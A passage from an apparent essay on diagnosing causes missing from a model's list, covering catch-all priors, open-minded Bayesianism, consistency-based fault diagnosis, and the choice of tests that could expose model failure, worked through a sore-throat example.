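The extra states can greatly increase computation. HUGIN works with tables covering groups of related variables. A table for ten variables with three states each has 59,049 entries, and giving every variable a fourth state raises this to more than a million. The method is also hard to apply to continuous variables.

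### How large should the catch-all be?

The prior is easier to check than $x$, because a clinic can count how many patients eventually receive a diagnosis that was not on the list. Without such records, the designer or an expert has to estimate the prior, and people seem to underestimate the probability of causes that a list leaves out.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this with fault trees, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their full tree for a car that won't start had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated the share of failures due to each branch. Other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed, so the share belonging to those branches should have moved to "all other problems".

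| Branches shown | Share that "all other problems" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|
| All six named branches | – | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition and vandalism removed | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system and other engine faults removed | 61.1% | 22.7% |

The middle column adds the full-tree group's estimates for the missing branches to the 7.8% that group gave the catch-all. In both shortened trees, participants moved less than a third of the missing share to the catch-all and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics also gave the catch-all too small a share. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found a similar bias among managers in the hospitality industry.

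Fischhoff and colleagues attributed the result to availability. People judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause missing from the page comes to mind less easily. Hirt and Castellan (1988) suggested that participants might instead have stretched the remaining categories, such as by counting some ignition faults as battery faults. In that case, part of the apparent error is a disagreement about what the labels mean. Fox and Clemen (2005) argued that people start by dividing probability equally among the categories they see and then adjust too little. An equal division gives each branch 14% in the full tree and 25% in the shortened ones, so starting there would also raise the catch-all by too little.

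Clearer definitions would help if people were stretching categories, and naming more of the missing causes would help if they had forgotten them. The error could easily matter for the woman with glandular fever, because with $x$ at 1/16, raising the catch-all's prior from 5% to 15% raises its posterior from 31% to 60%.

### Comparing only the causes on the list

Salmon's solution is to leave the catch-all out of the calculation. For two stated theories $T_1$ and $T_2$, dividing one application of Bayes' rule by the other cancels the denominator, which is the only place where the catch-all appears:

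$$\frac{P(T_1 \mid e)}{P(T_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)} \times \frac{P(e \mid T_1)}{P(e \mid T_2)}$$

For the woman, the prior odds of a cold over strep throat are 4 to 1, and the findings are ten times as probable under a cold as under strep throat, so the posterior odds are 40 to 1. These odds are the same whether the catch-all's posterior is 0.7% or 75%. In the first case, the probability of a cold is 97% and of strep throat 2.4%. In the second, the probabilities are 24% and 0.6%.

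The program can therefore conclude that a cold is much more probable than strep throat, but not that the patient probably has a cold. That may be enough for Salmon's purpose, because he agrees with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn that scientists choose between rival theories and don't abandon an old theory until they have a replacement. But a doctor can decline to choose, and Chow's rule for when to decline requires the probability that the diagnosis is right, which can't be calculated from the ratio of the two probabilities alone.

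Salmon gives a historical example of what a comparison can leave out. Galileo saw Venus go through a broad range of phases, which Copernicus's system predicted and Ptolemy's ruled out. On that evidence, the ratio favours Copernicus without limit. However, the best observers had found no yearly shift in the positions of the stars, which a moving earth should produce unless the stars were almost unimaginably far away. Tycho Brahe's system fitted both observations by keeping the earth still and putting the other planets in orbit around the sun. Salmon considers it the best theory available until Newton, but an astronomer comparing only Ptolemy with Copernicus would not have considered it.

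Other philosophers have kept the catch-all but limited what anyone may claim about it. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) traces the idea to Abner Shimony (1970), who regarded a catch-all as a way to stay open-minded but advised against giving it a numerical prior. An agent who follows this advice can still rank the listed causes, but it can't give any of them an absolute probability because it doesn't know how much probability the catch-all leaves for them.

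John Earman (1992) described the catch-all as a reserve of probability for theories that nobody has proposed yet. When someone proposes one, its prior comes out of the reserve and the older theories keep theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical version, where discovering a disease reduces "some unknown disease" to "one of the remaining unknown diseases". For example, if the reserve is 5% and glandular fever takes 3%, 2% remains. An agent with such a reserve can assign priors to all the stated causes, but it still can't calculate their posteriors because it lacks the catch-all's $x$.

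Earman himself was not satisfied with the scheme. It gives later theories smaller and smaller priors, although discovering a disease later does not make it rarer. He also thought that drawing on a reserve was a poor description of scientific revolutions, which introduce radically new theories.

Kyle Stanford (2006) gave a historical reason for taking the reserve seriously. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories as well as the accepted one. He concluded that today's scientists probably face such "unconceived alternatives" too. He thought they could still use a theory to make predictions and guide action without believing it to be true. Similarly, a doctor may know that patients with certain findings recover with rest, whatever the cause. But before giving a treatment aimed at one cause,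 such as an antibiotic for strep throat, the doctor needs reason to think the patient has that cause.

### When someone thinks of a new cause

Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted a rule for updating probabilities when a new hypothesis arrives. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen follows the rules and 20% if it does not. All five test positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion if the kitchen follows the rules and one in 3,125 if it does not, so with equal priors the odds are about three million to one that the kitchen breaks the rules. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive.

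Standard Bayesian updating can't raise the probability of a hypothesis outside the original list, because that probability starts at zero and multiplying zero by any likelihood leaves it at zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore include a catch-all from the start, defined as every probability distribution over the findings that no stated hypothesis covers. They describe two ways to handle its unknown probabilities.

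"Vocal" open-minded Bayesianism carries them through the calculation as symbols. If $\tau$ is the catch-all's prior and $x$ is the probability it gives to five positive tests, the probability of a careless kitchen is approximately

$$\frac{(1-\tau) \times 0.00016}{(1-\tau) \times 0.00016 + \tau x}$$

This is close to 100% if $x$ is tiny, but only about 1.6% if $\tau$ is 1% and $x$ is 1. The inspector can see from the formula how much her conclusion depends on what she hasn't considered, but she can't get a figure to act on from it. "Silent" open-minded Bayesianism leaves the symbols out and makes every statement conditional on the list, so she would say that if the kitchen is either careful or careless, it is almost certainly careless.

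When the inspector adds contaminated strips to the list, she takes their prior from the catch-all, and the odds between the two older hypotheses stay at three million to one. The five positive tests can then count as evidence for the new hypothesis, even though she had them before she added it. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, the probability of contaminated strips is 99.97%, assuming one of the three is true. With a prior of one in a thousand, it is still 86%.

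The rule applies only after someone has thought of the new hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn note that evidence that is very unlikely under every listed hypothesis may prompt a search for another, but their model doesn't cover the decision to introduce one. A diagnostic program that can't propose diseases outside its list would need a doctor to do so.

Allowing old evidence to support new hypotheses also has a drawback. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that it removes the classical guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will eventually match those of the true hypothesis if that hypothesis is on the list. Someone could keep proposing false hypotheses made to fit the data so far, and each would start with an undeserved advantage. The paper's remedy is to treat each new hypothesis as if it had given the past data the same probability the agent did, so that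 those data count neither for nor against it. Under this rule, the inspector's five positive dishes would not support the contaminated-strips hypothesis, and she would need new evidence. The rule protects her from explanations invented to fit the data, but it also prevents her from counting the observation that made her suspicious.

### Calling a component abnormal without saying how

Consistency-based diagnosis, an engineering method that Raymond Reiter formalised in 1987, avoids $x$. It needs only a description of how each component behaves when it works. If the observations contradict that description, at least one component must be abnormal, and the method looks for the smallest sets of components that could be responsible. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) contrasts this method with the kind of diagnosis discussed so far, which needs a model of every fault and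 so can't diagnose one that nobody anticipated.

Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, gives an example with two logic gates. Gate A is an AND gate, so its output $x$ (no longer the likelihood above) should be 1 only if its inputs $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Gate O is an OR gate, and its output $d$ should be 1 if $x$ or a third input $c$ is 1. With $ab_A$ for "A is abnormal" and $ab_O$ for "O is abnormal", the model is

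$$\neg ab_A \rightarrow (x \leftrightarrow (a \wedge b)), \qquad \neg ab_O \rightarrow (d \leftrightarrow (x \vee c))$$

The model places no restriction on an abnormal gate. Suppose the inputs are $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$, and the output is $d = 0$. There are four possible assumptions about the gates:

| Gate A | Gate O | Consistent with the observation? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | No, because $c = 1$ should make the output 1 |
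| Abnormal | Normal | No, for the same reason |
| Normal | Abnormal | Yes |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | Yes |

The smallest set that removes the contradiction contains only gate O, so the diagnosis is that O is faulty. This would be correct whether O had melted, cracked or failed in a way no engineer had seen before. Bertossi's method also counts the last row as a diagnosis, but ranks the smaller set above it. Some such ranking is necessary because, as Tematelewo points out, calling every component faulty always removes the contradiction.

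Two explanations may still be tied. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, $c$ is 0 and the output is 0, a fault in either gate would explain the output. Tematelewo works through a similar tie in an invented network of five rain gauges, two of them blocked, where two pairs of gauges could account for the inconsistent readings. To choose between the pairs, he uses the reported amounts of rain and the fact that a blocked gauge reports none. So even this method can need some knowledge of how components fail.

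The method can also identify the wrong part as faulty, because the designer decides which parts can fail in the model. Bertossi's model includes the gates but not the wires. If the wire carrying $c$ breaks and gate O receives 0 instead of 1, O correctly outputs 0, but the method still labels it abnormal. Replacing O won't fix the fault. Cayrac, Dubois and Prade (2013) note in *Practical model-based diagnosis with qualitative possibilistic uncertainty* that faults that change a system's structure, such as an accidental connection between two wires, lie outside the framework.

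If the technician now adds "gate O works" to the model, no assumption about gate A will fit the observation. In *Local Diagnosis*, Wassermann states Reiter's general condition that a diagnosis exists only if the observation is consistent with the system description. An empty result can therefore be useful, since it shows that the fault must lie in one of the model's fixed assumptions.

### Adding an "unknown" fault

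Reiter's version put no restrictions on what a faulty component might do. Theseider Dupré's *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited* describes how researchers added separate fault modes in 1989. For example, an AND gate may be "stuck at 0", meaning it outputs 0 whatever its inputs. Fault modes make diagnoses more specific, but if the list of them is strict, the true cause may again be missing from it.

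Suppose the only permitted faults are "stuck at 0" and "stuck at 1", and a fault doesn't change between tests. The first test is the one in the table, where the OR gate gives 0 when its input $c$ is 1. In the second test, all three circuit inputs are 0 and the output is 1. The first result rules out a normal OR gate and one stuck at 1, and the second rules out one stuck at 0. This holds whatever state we assume for gate A, so no permitted diagnosis fits both results, even though the OR gate may be inverting its output.

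De Kleer and Williams (1989) dealt with this by giving each component an "unknown" mode that makes no predictions. The program can then diagnose that the OR gate has failed in some way not on the list. A low prior keeps the program from choosing this mode too readily. Suppose "stuck at 0" has a prior of 1%, "unknown" has a prior of 0.01%, and an unknown fault makes both outputs equally probable. After the first test, "stuck at 0" is 200 times as probable as "unknown". The second test rules out "stuck at 0" and leaves "unknown" as the only possibility.

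Assuming equal probabilities is another guess at the catch-all's likelihood. It does little harm here because a gate has only two possible outputs and the tests can rule out every named alternative. In medicine, most findings make a disease less probable without ruling it out, so the catch-all's probability depends on how its likelihood compares with those of the named diseases, and the guess matters much more.

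A fault that predicts nothing is also compatible with any later observation. Theseider Dupré gives the example of a tank whose supply pump is failing. The inflow drops, and a control system reduces the outflow in response. If the model includes only the direction of each change, there is no way to tell which reduction is larger, so the pump fault is consistent with the water level rising, falling or staying the same. Some researchers therefore require a diagnosis to imply the findings, not just be consistent with them (abductive diagnosis). An "unknown" fault can't meet that requirement because it is defined to predict nothing.

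Cayrac and colleagues propose a compromise for diagnosing satellite faults. Their program accepts a description of an abnormal output, such as "this filter's output is noisy", as a diagnosis even if no known fault predicts it. Engineers can give known faults priority and then decide whether the new description corresponds to a real fault. The description alone may be enough for a repair. The medical equivalent would be "fever and swollen glands, cause unknown", which claims less than "a cold".

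They also doubt that a full model of normal behaviour is practical for most real systems, except perhaps digital circuits. A human body would be even harder to model because healthy people vary. Tematelewo faced a milder version of this problem, because rain gauges a few kilometres apart can correctly give different readings. He replaced logical contradiction with a statistical test, which treats a reading as inconsistent if it is improbable given the neighbouring readings. This makes the method usable on noisy data, but what counts as abnormal then depends on a threshold, and a working gauge in an unusual local shower may be classed as abnormal.

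### Drawing a boundary around each known class

Computer vision researchers have studied this problem in classifiers. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) builds on earlier work on open-set recognition, in which a program must label images from known classes and reject images from classes it has never seen.

Suppose an ordinary classifier has two classes with centres at 0 and 10 on some measurement, and the score for each class falls with the squared distance from its centre. A case at 100 is far from both centres but closer to 10, so after the program rescales the two scores to sum to one, the second class gets almost 100%. A threshold on that probability would not reject the case. Open-set recognition instead gives each class a bounded region. If each region extended 3 units from its centre, the program would reject anything below −3, between 3 and 7, or above 13.

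Bendale and Boult measure the danger by the "open space risk" of a class. Let $f(x)$ be positive where the program recognises input $x$ as a member of the class, $\mathcal{O}$ the region far from every known training example, and $S$ a large ball containing both that region and the examples. The risk is

$$R_{\mathcal{O}} = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S} f(x)\,dx}$$

or roughly the share of the class's territory that lies where the program has no experience. They prove that if a score decreases with distance from the known examples, some threshold will bring this risk down to any desired level, including zero. At zero, however, the program may recognise little beyond the examples it has already seen. They also warn that merely having a rejection rule is not enough. For example, rejecting cases near the line between two classes still leaves the program confident about cases far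 out on either side.

This approach sets a boundary around each known class, so it doesn't need a probability for the findings under "something else". It works best when unknown classes look different from known ones, which a boundary drawn from known classes alone cannot guarantee. For example, a boundary around colds that excluded the woman with glandular fever would also exclude real colds with the same findings.

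## Which evidence could expose the model's failure?

Some real colds produce the same four findings as the woman's glandular fever, so the sore-throat program needs another finding and has to choose a test to request.

A blood test for glandular fever antibodies would be a good choice. It comes back negative in nearly everyone with a cold or strep throat, so a positive result would count against both. But a program that relies on the two-cause model will calculate that the test is worthless, because the model predicts a negative result for either cause.

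### What a test is worth

The value of information of a test is how much the program can expect to reduce its loss by deciding after it sees the result instead of before. Let $a$ be an action, such as naming a cold or abstaining, $L(a)$ the loss from that action, and $y$ a possible result. The value is

$$V = \min_a E[L(a)] \;-\; \sum_y P(y)\,\min_a E[L(a) \mid y]$$

The first term is the expected loss of the best action now. The second is the expected loss of the best action after each result, averaged over the results. The test's value is never negative, because the program can ignore the result, but it may be less than the test's cost. The value is zero if no result would change the action.

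Expected information gain leaves the decision out and measures how much a test should reduce uncertainty about the cause. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. It is 1 bit for two equally probable causes and 0.19 bits if one of the two has a probability of 97%. The expected gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

$$\text{EIG} = H[P(c)] \;-\; \sum_y P(y)\,H[P(c \mid y)]$$

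*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) calls this the most commonly used criterion in its field, in which a program uses a statistical model to choose experiments. In the adaptive version, the program runs the most informative experiment, updates its probabilities and chooses again.

Every probability in both formulas comes from the model. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only as well as the model matches reality. They consider this arguably unavoidable, because the calculation has to account for data that nobody has collected yet. They suggest that rules of thumb may do better where nobody can build an accurate model.

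If each result of a test is equally likely under every listed cause, no result can change the posterior. The test's expected information gain and value of information are then both zero, so the program will never order it.

### A third culture or an antibody test

Given another sore-throat patient's findings, the model assigns a probability of 97% to a cold and 3% to strep throat. The model-failure probability ε* is 18.6%, calculated from a conflict of 4.5 and a prior failure probability of 1%. The loss is 1 for an error and 0.1 for abstaining. The doctor can order test A, another culture for the bacterium, or test B, the antibody test.

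| True cause | Test A comes back clear | Test B comes back clear |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 95% | 95% |
| Strep throat | 5% | 95% |
| Unlisted cause | 95% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) |

The figures in the last row are assumptions. A designer has to supply them from outside the two-cause model, which does not cover an unlisted cause.

A program that treats the model as certainly correct names a cold if it has no test result, with an expected loss of 0.03. Test A comes back clear with probability 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.923, and the program still names a cold. With probability 0.077 the result is abnormal, which lowers the probability of a cold to 63%, and the program abstains. The expected loss with test A is 0.03 × 0.05 + 0.077 × 0.1 = 0.0092, a reduction of about 0.021. The program calculates no reduction from test B, because all the listed causes predict the same result for it.

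A program that allows for the model's failure starts with probabilities of 79.0% for a cold, 2.4% for strep throat and 18.6% for an unlisted cause. Naming a cold would have an expected loss of 0.21, so the program abstains, which has a loss of 0.1. A clear result on test A raises the probability of a cold to 81%, still below the 90% required to answer, and an abnormal result lowers it. Because the program abstains either way, test A does not reduce its expected loss.

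Test B comes back clear with probability 0.814 × 0.95 + 0.186 × 0.2 = 0.81. After a clear result, a cold has a probability of 92.5%, so the program names it. After an abnormal result, an unlisted cause has a probability of 79%, so the program abstains. The expected loss is 0.060 from wrong answers after a clear result plus 0.019 from abstaining after an abnormal one, or 0.079 in total, so test B is worth about 0.021. The two programs rank the tests in opposite orders.

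All of test B's value here comes from clear results. The program would abstain without the test, so an abnormal result changes its probabilities but not its action. At a lower ε*, the program would name a cold without the test, and the value would come from abnormal results that stop it from doing so.

| Model-failure probability ε* | Value of test A | Value of test B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.021 | 0 |
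| 1% | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.042 |
| 18.6% | 0 | 0.021 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |

Test B has some value once ε* is above 0.5%, and is worth more than test A above 3.5%. Its value peaks at about 0.049 when ε* is 7.2%, where answering and abstaining are equally good. When ε* is 30%, the probability of a cold is just under 90% even after a clear result.

The value of test B depends as much on the assumed 20% chance that the unlisted cause gives a clear result as it does on ε*. With ε* at 18.6%, the test loses all its value if that chance is above 32%, while its value rises to 0.046 if the chance is 5%.

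The order of the tests matters too. At 18.6%, test A is worth nothing by itself, but after a clear test B it is worth 0.022, because the program would then answer, and strep throat is again one of the main ways it could be wrong. This calculation assumes that the two results are independent given the cause. A doctor who follows these numbers would check whether the list applies before ordering more tests to choose among the causes on it.

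Expected information gain gives similar results, except that test A provides some information about the cause, though too little to change what the program does. Under the two-cause model, the expected gain is 0.105 bits for test A and zero for test B. With the unlisted cause included, it is 0.087 bits for A and 0.333 bits for B.

### When a wrong model chooses the tests

Suppose the patient has glandular fever and the program chooses tests as if its model were correct. It orders the third culture, which has a 95% chance of coming back clear. If it does, the probability of a cold rises from 97% to 99.8%. No single further test would now change the program's answer, so it stops and diagnoses a cold. A program that maximised information gain with no limit on testing would keep ordering cultures, because under its model each culture still has a small expected information gain, while the antibody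 test has none.

Catanach and Das (2023) warn in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* that a method with a misspecified model can keep making similar queries and collect poor data. They describe this as a known danger but don't test it. Tang and colleagues point out that these methods use the model both to choose the data and to interpret them, so an error in the model harms both steps.

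In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) measured the damage in 1,000 simulated experiments. The true relation between an input, which ranged from 0 to 100, and an outcome was a quadratic curve with random noise. In each experiment, one program made 100 measurements, choosing each for its expected information gain, and another measured at random points. The researchers compared the two programs' predictions over the whole input range.

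When the program fitted a quadratic or cubic curve, its model could represent the truth. Choosing measurements then produced good predictions faster than random sampling did, and both methods ended at the same accuracy. When the program fitted a straight line, chosen measurements produced worse predictions than random ones, and the gap was larger when the line approximated the curve less well.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, but the program assumes a straight line. Measurements at the two ends determine a line's slope best, so the program measures only there and fits $y = x$. At the midpoint, this line predicts 0.5, but the true value is 0.25. The program doesn't measure there because, with measurements divided equally between the ends, its variance for the line's height is half as large at the midpoint as at either end, so it calculates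 that a midpoint measurement would be less informative. The fitted line's mean squared error over the whole range is 1/30, six times that of the best straight line (1/180). A line fitted to evenly spread measurements would approach the best one.

Surprising results cannot make the program measure in the middle either. Sloman and colleagues note that for regression models of this kind, the formula for choosing the next measurement does not include earlier outcomes. The experimenter could therefore plan the entire sequence of measurements before collecting any data.

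The researchers found the same problem in a nonlinear task, where a program learned simulated people's preferences by offering them gambles. The program assumed expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice, but the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. Selecting the gambles adaptively led to worse predictions than selecting them at random.

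In the regression experiments, the disadvantage of chosen measurements over random ones nearly disappeared when the straight-line model assumed noise with a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of the true 100. The larger assumed noise also changed which measurements the program chose, so Sloman and colleagues reran the experiment with the original choices. The improvement was nearly the same, so it came mostly from vaguer predictions rather than better measurements. They acknowledge the drawback that the same data then support only weaker conclusions. In the throat model, the equivalent would be to lower a 95% rate to, say, 80%. The program would be less confident, but the listed causes would still predict the same antibody test result, so the program would still not order the test.

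### Getting better answers from a wrong model

Several groups have changed the criterion for choosing experiments. In *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*, Overstall and McGree (2019) use one model to plan the experiment and another to analyse it. They simulate results from the planning model and look for the experiment in which the analysis model would perform best on those results. The planning model may be more realistic, while the analysis model is simple enough to compute with and interpret.

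In one of their examples, the analysis model was a nonlinear curve and the planning model allowed for discrepancies from it. The resulting designs were a compromise between conventional designs and ones that spread the measurements evenly. In another, the analysis model was a linear regression, and the planning model let every combination of settings have its own average outcome. The resulting criterion shared properties with classical criteria that encourage repeated measurements. Repeats are useful because the variation among them shows how large the random noise is, whether or not the regression is right.

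Barlas and colleagues change the updating rule as well as the choice of experiment. Their generalised Bayesian design replaces the probability of the data in Bayes' rule with a loss function, which can give less weight to results that look contaminated. One version gives a result $y$ a weight proportional to

$$\left(1 + \frac{(y-\gamma)^2}{c^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the centre of the expected results and $c$ sets how quickly the weight falls. A result three times $c$ from the centre gets 1/√10, or about 32%, of the maximum weight.

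They tested the method on four problems, covering cases where the model was correct, the data contained outliers, or the noise assumption was wrong. It helped most with outliers. In locating two hidden signal sources, it beat the standard method when some readings were corrupted, but the standard method worked well when only the noise assumption was wrong. In a study of drug concentrations, where each reading had a 50% chance of being an outlier, the version with this weighting often did best. It did worse than the standard method when the model was correct, because it learned more slowly.

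The formula gives less weight to a single reading that no listed cause predicts, whether that reading is an error or the only sign of an unlisted disease. This is sensible when equipment is faulty but risky when a cause is missing. Barlas and colleagues did not test a case where the true cause was missing from the list.

Tang and colleagues multiply the expected information gain by a factor that favours data representative of the cases the program will later handle. A misspecified model has a fixed error that no amount of data can remove, and another error from learning from a limited sample. These errors can add up or partly cancel. A second factor favours what Tang and colleagues call de-amplifying data, which are meant to make the errors cancel.

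The full criterion gave the lowest error in all three of the researchers' simulations with a wrong model. But in two of them, which involved locating signal sources and modelling drug concentrations, its data were less representative than any other method's. Representativeness therefore can't explain the advantage in those two, and the researchers attribute it to errors cancelling out. Barlas and colleagues later compared the criterion with other methods, using different kinds of misspecification and a different measure of error. On the drug problem it did so much worse than the others that they left it out of the main plot.

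None of these methods would select test B if the two-cause model were the one being analysed. The result would leave the probabilities of a cold and strep throat unchanged, so the analysis in Overstall and McGree's scheme would reach the same conclusion with or without it. The loss function in generalised Bayesian design would treat both causes alike, and the gain would be zero. Tang and colleagues multiply their other factors by the information gain, so their product would also be zero. The methods are designed to draw better conclusions from a model that people intend to keep using, not to discover that its list is incomplete.

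### Designs that look for lack of fit

Statisticians had considered that other goal, planning experiments to reveal whether a simple model leaves something out, decades earlier. Atkinson (1972), in *Planning experiments to detect inadequate regression models*, wrote down extra terms that the simple model lacks, such as a curve in addition to a straight line, and chose measurements that would show whether those terms are needed. Jones and Mitchell (1978), in *Design criteria for detecting model inadequacy*, addressed the case where the form of the missing part is unknown. They considered all departures from the simple model of a given overall size and looked for designs that would best detect the hardest one, or the average one.

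For the straight line between 0 and 1, suppose a share $m$ of the measurements is at the midpoint and the rest is divided equally between the ends. The information about the slope is proportional to $1-m$, and the information about a possible curve is proportional to $m(1-m)$. With no measurements in the middle, the experiment gives the most information about the slope but cannot detect a curve. Detection is best at $m = 1/2$, which halves the information about the slope. As a compromise, putting a fifth of the measurements in the middle loses only 20% of the information about the slope and provides 64% of the greatest possible information about the curve.

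Catanach and Das give a modern version that applies to any model with stated probabilities. Their expected discriminatory information measures how strongly an experiment should favour an alternative model $M^*$ over the supplied model $M$ if the alternative is true:

$$\text{EDI} = \sum_y P(y \mid M^*)\,\log_2\frac{P(y \mid M^*)}{P(y \mid M)}$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, applied to the results of a test not yet run. With the unlisted cause as the alternative, it is 0.008 bits for the third culture and 2.75 bits for the antibody test. If the patient has the unlisted disease, a typical antibody result would multiply the odds of model failure by $2^{2.75}$, or almost 7, while the culture would barely change them.

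Catanach and Das use the example of a weight on a spring. The supplied model contains one moving mass, but the real system has a second, unseen mass attached to the first by another spring. The engineer has a sensor that can record the first mass's position, its velocity or a mixture of the two. According to the supplied model, velocity alone gives the most information about the first mass's motion. A mixture gives less of that information but makes the second mass easier to detect. The engineer doesn't know how stiff the hidden springs are, so Catanach and Das averaged the criterion over a range of stiffnesses for one of them. As that spring gets stiffer, the second mass moves less and the two models become harder to tell apart.

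They also define a measure of how far an experiment would move the analyst's conclusions toward those of the true model. This can be negative, which means that the analyst would be better off without the data. In a simplified model of an F-16 aircraft, the measure's sensitivity to model errors varied by a factor of about four across experimental designs, while expected information gain varied much less. An engineer could therefore choose a much more robust design and lose only a little information.

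### Evidence that could count against every listed cause

A designer can look for tests like B without computing any of these criteria. It is easiest to start with predictions that all the listed causes share. A cold and strep throat both normally leave the spleen at its usual size, while glandular fever often enlarges it, so a doctor can feel the patient's abdomen to check for this. Mr Holmes's seismometer worked the same way, since its zero reading counted against both a burglary and an earthquake. When the seismometer moves, it can also help distinguish between the two, so one test may serve both purposes.

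Evidence can also show that a model's background assumptions are wrong, and checking them may take only a question. Laskey proposes attaching "rebuttals", a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, to each part of a causal model. A rebuttal is a condition under which the stated probabilities do not apply. For the throat culture, one rebuttal is that the patient has recently taken antibiotics. The program can check for these conditions and warn the doctor when one is true.

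Representing every rebuttal as a variable would double the size of the network, and some rebuttals are expensive to check. Laskey therefore suggests a simplified calculation in which a true rebuttal breaks the link between a finding and its causes. Suppose a patient's culture is negative, although other evidence leaves no doubt that the patient has strep throat. Under normal conditions, 5% of strep infections give a negative culture. If 60% of cultures are negative after antibiotics, the negative result multiplies the odds that the patient has taken antibiotics by 12. This raises a 10% probability to 57%, so the doctor should ask whether the patient has taken them.

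Interventions can also expose a missing cause, especially if someone intervenes on each variable in turn. Suppose a bearing runs hot and vibrates, and the program lists two explanations. Either vibration heats the bearing through friction, or heat loosens the bearing and makes it vibrate. An engineer cools the bearing, and it vibrates as much as before. She then clamps it to stop the vibration, and it stays just as hot. From the first experiment alone, the program would conclude that vibration causes the heat, and from the second alone, the opposite. Together, the experiments contradict both explanations, which suggests a common cause such as dirty oil.

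When a single odd reading causes the conflict, the best evidence may be an independent measurement of the same quantity. Suppose an instrument is faulty in 1 case in 100 and a faulty one always reads too low. Two such instruments of different makes would both read too low in only about 1 case in 10,000, if they fail independently. If they agree, measurement error is an unlikely explanation, which leaves a rare listed cause or an unlisted one. Independence needs checking too, since the two instruments may share a power supply or a technician.

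The later course of the illness is also evidence. Most colds and treated strep infections are over within two weeks, while glandular fever can last much longer. Suppose 95% of patients with either listed disease recover in that time, but only 20% of those with the unlisted one do. Waiting two weeks then has the same probabilities as test B, and the same value of 0.021 before subtracting the harm from the delay. The doctor should write down the expected recovery date at the first visit, because it is easy to explain a slow recovery afterwards as an unusually long cold.

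### Does one have to suspect the alternative already?

A sceptic could say that these methods assume what they are meant to discover. The value of test B depended on the 20% figure for the unlisted cause, and Catanach and Das's criterion needs an alternative model. Someone who already knows enough to supply those numbers for glandular fever could add glandular fever to the list.

The objection is right about the value of a test but wrong about how to interpret the result. If the model applies, an antibody test has a 5% chance of being abnormal whichever listed cause is present. With three such tests, independent under the model, two or more would be abnormal in only 0.7% of patients. The doctor can therefore work out before testing how surprising each result would be without specifying an alternative, and needs one only to estimate how often the tests would detect an unlisted disease.

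A rough estimate may be enough for that. A designer with no idea how an unlisted cause would affect the antibody test might assume that a clear and an abnormal result are equally likely. When ε* is 5%, that guess still gives test B a value of 0.019. When ε* is 18.6%, the value is zero, because a clear result would not be reassuring enough for the program to answer. A rough estimate can therefore justify a test while the program is inclined to answer, but once it is abstaining, the designer needs a more specific alternative to show that a single test would lead it to answer again.

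Random or evenly spread measurements can be chosen without an alternative model, and in Sloman and colleagues' experiments they did better than measurements chosen using a wrong model. They are practical when each measurement takes little time or money, as in a simulation or a factory. A doctor can't order blood tests at random, but a clinic could give every hundredth patient a standard set of tests chosen without using the program.

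Even then, someone has to decide what goes into the set. Many predictions are the same for a cold and strep throat, including that the patient's eyes will stay the same colour. Nearly all of them are useless to check because they would also hold for other throat diseases. To choose the spleen over the eyes, a designer has to know that some infections enlarge the spleen, but does not have to think of glandular fever.

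## What can be done while the cause remains unknown?

The antibody result may take days, but the woman with the sore throat needs care now. Her doctor can recommend rest, fluids and paracetamol, which suit a cold, strep throat and glandular fever alike.

An action needs no diagnosis if it is at least as good as every alternative under each plausible cause. With $L(a,c)$ as the loss from action $a$ when the cause is $c$, the condition is

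$$L(a,c) \le L(a',c) \quad \text{for every alternative } a' \text{ and every plausible cause } c$$

The probabilities don't matter here, because an action that is best under every cause is also best on average, however the causes are weighted. So the doctor doesn't need a prior for "some other cause" or a guess about what it predicts.

Few actions meet this condition. An antibiotic treats strep throat but does nothing for a cold, and amoxicillin often gives patients with glandular fever a rash. A weaker but more useful condition is that the action's loss is small under every cause. If the loss is never more than $h$, the expected loss can't be either. Avoiding contact sports for a few weeks is a minor inconvenience for the woman if she has a cold, and it protects her from a blow that could rupture her spleen if an unlisted infection has enlarged it.

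Good interim care also reduces the loss from abstaining. If it halves that loss from 0.1 to 0.05, the highest model-failure probability ε* at which the program would still diagnose the woman with a cold falls from 7.8% to 2.6%. Her ε* is 3.1%, so the program would now abstain. It would also abstain for the man with a 93% probability of strep throat, because the new threshold is 95%. But waiting without an antibiotic may cause him a loss greater than 0.05, so the designer shouldn't assume the same loss for everyone.

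Nobody can check an action against every unlisted cause, so the argument for taking it has to come from how the harm happens. For example, low blood oxygen damages the brain whatever the cause, so doctors give oxygen before they know why it is low. This rule has exceptions, because too much oxygen can harm some people with chronic lung disease.

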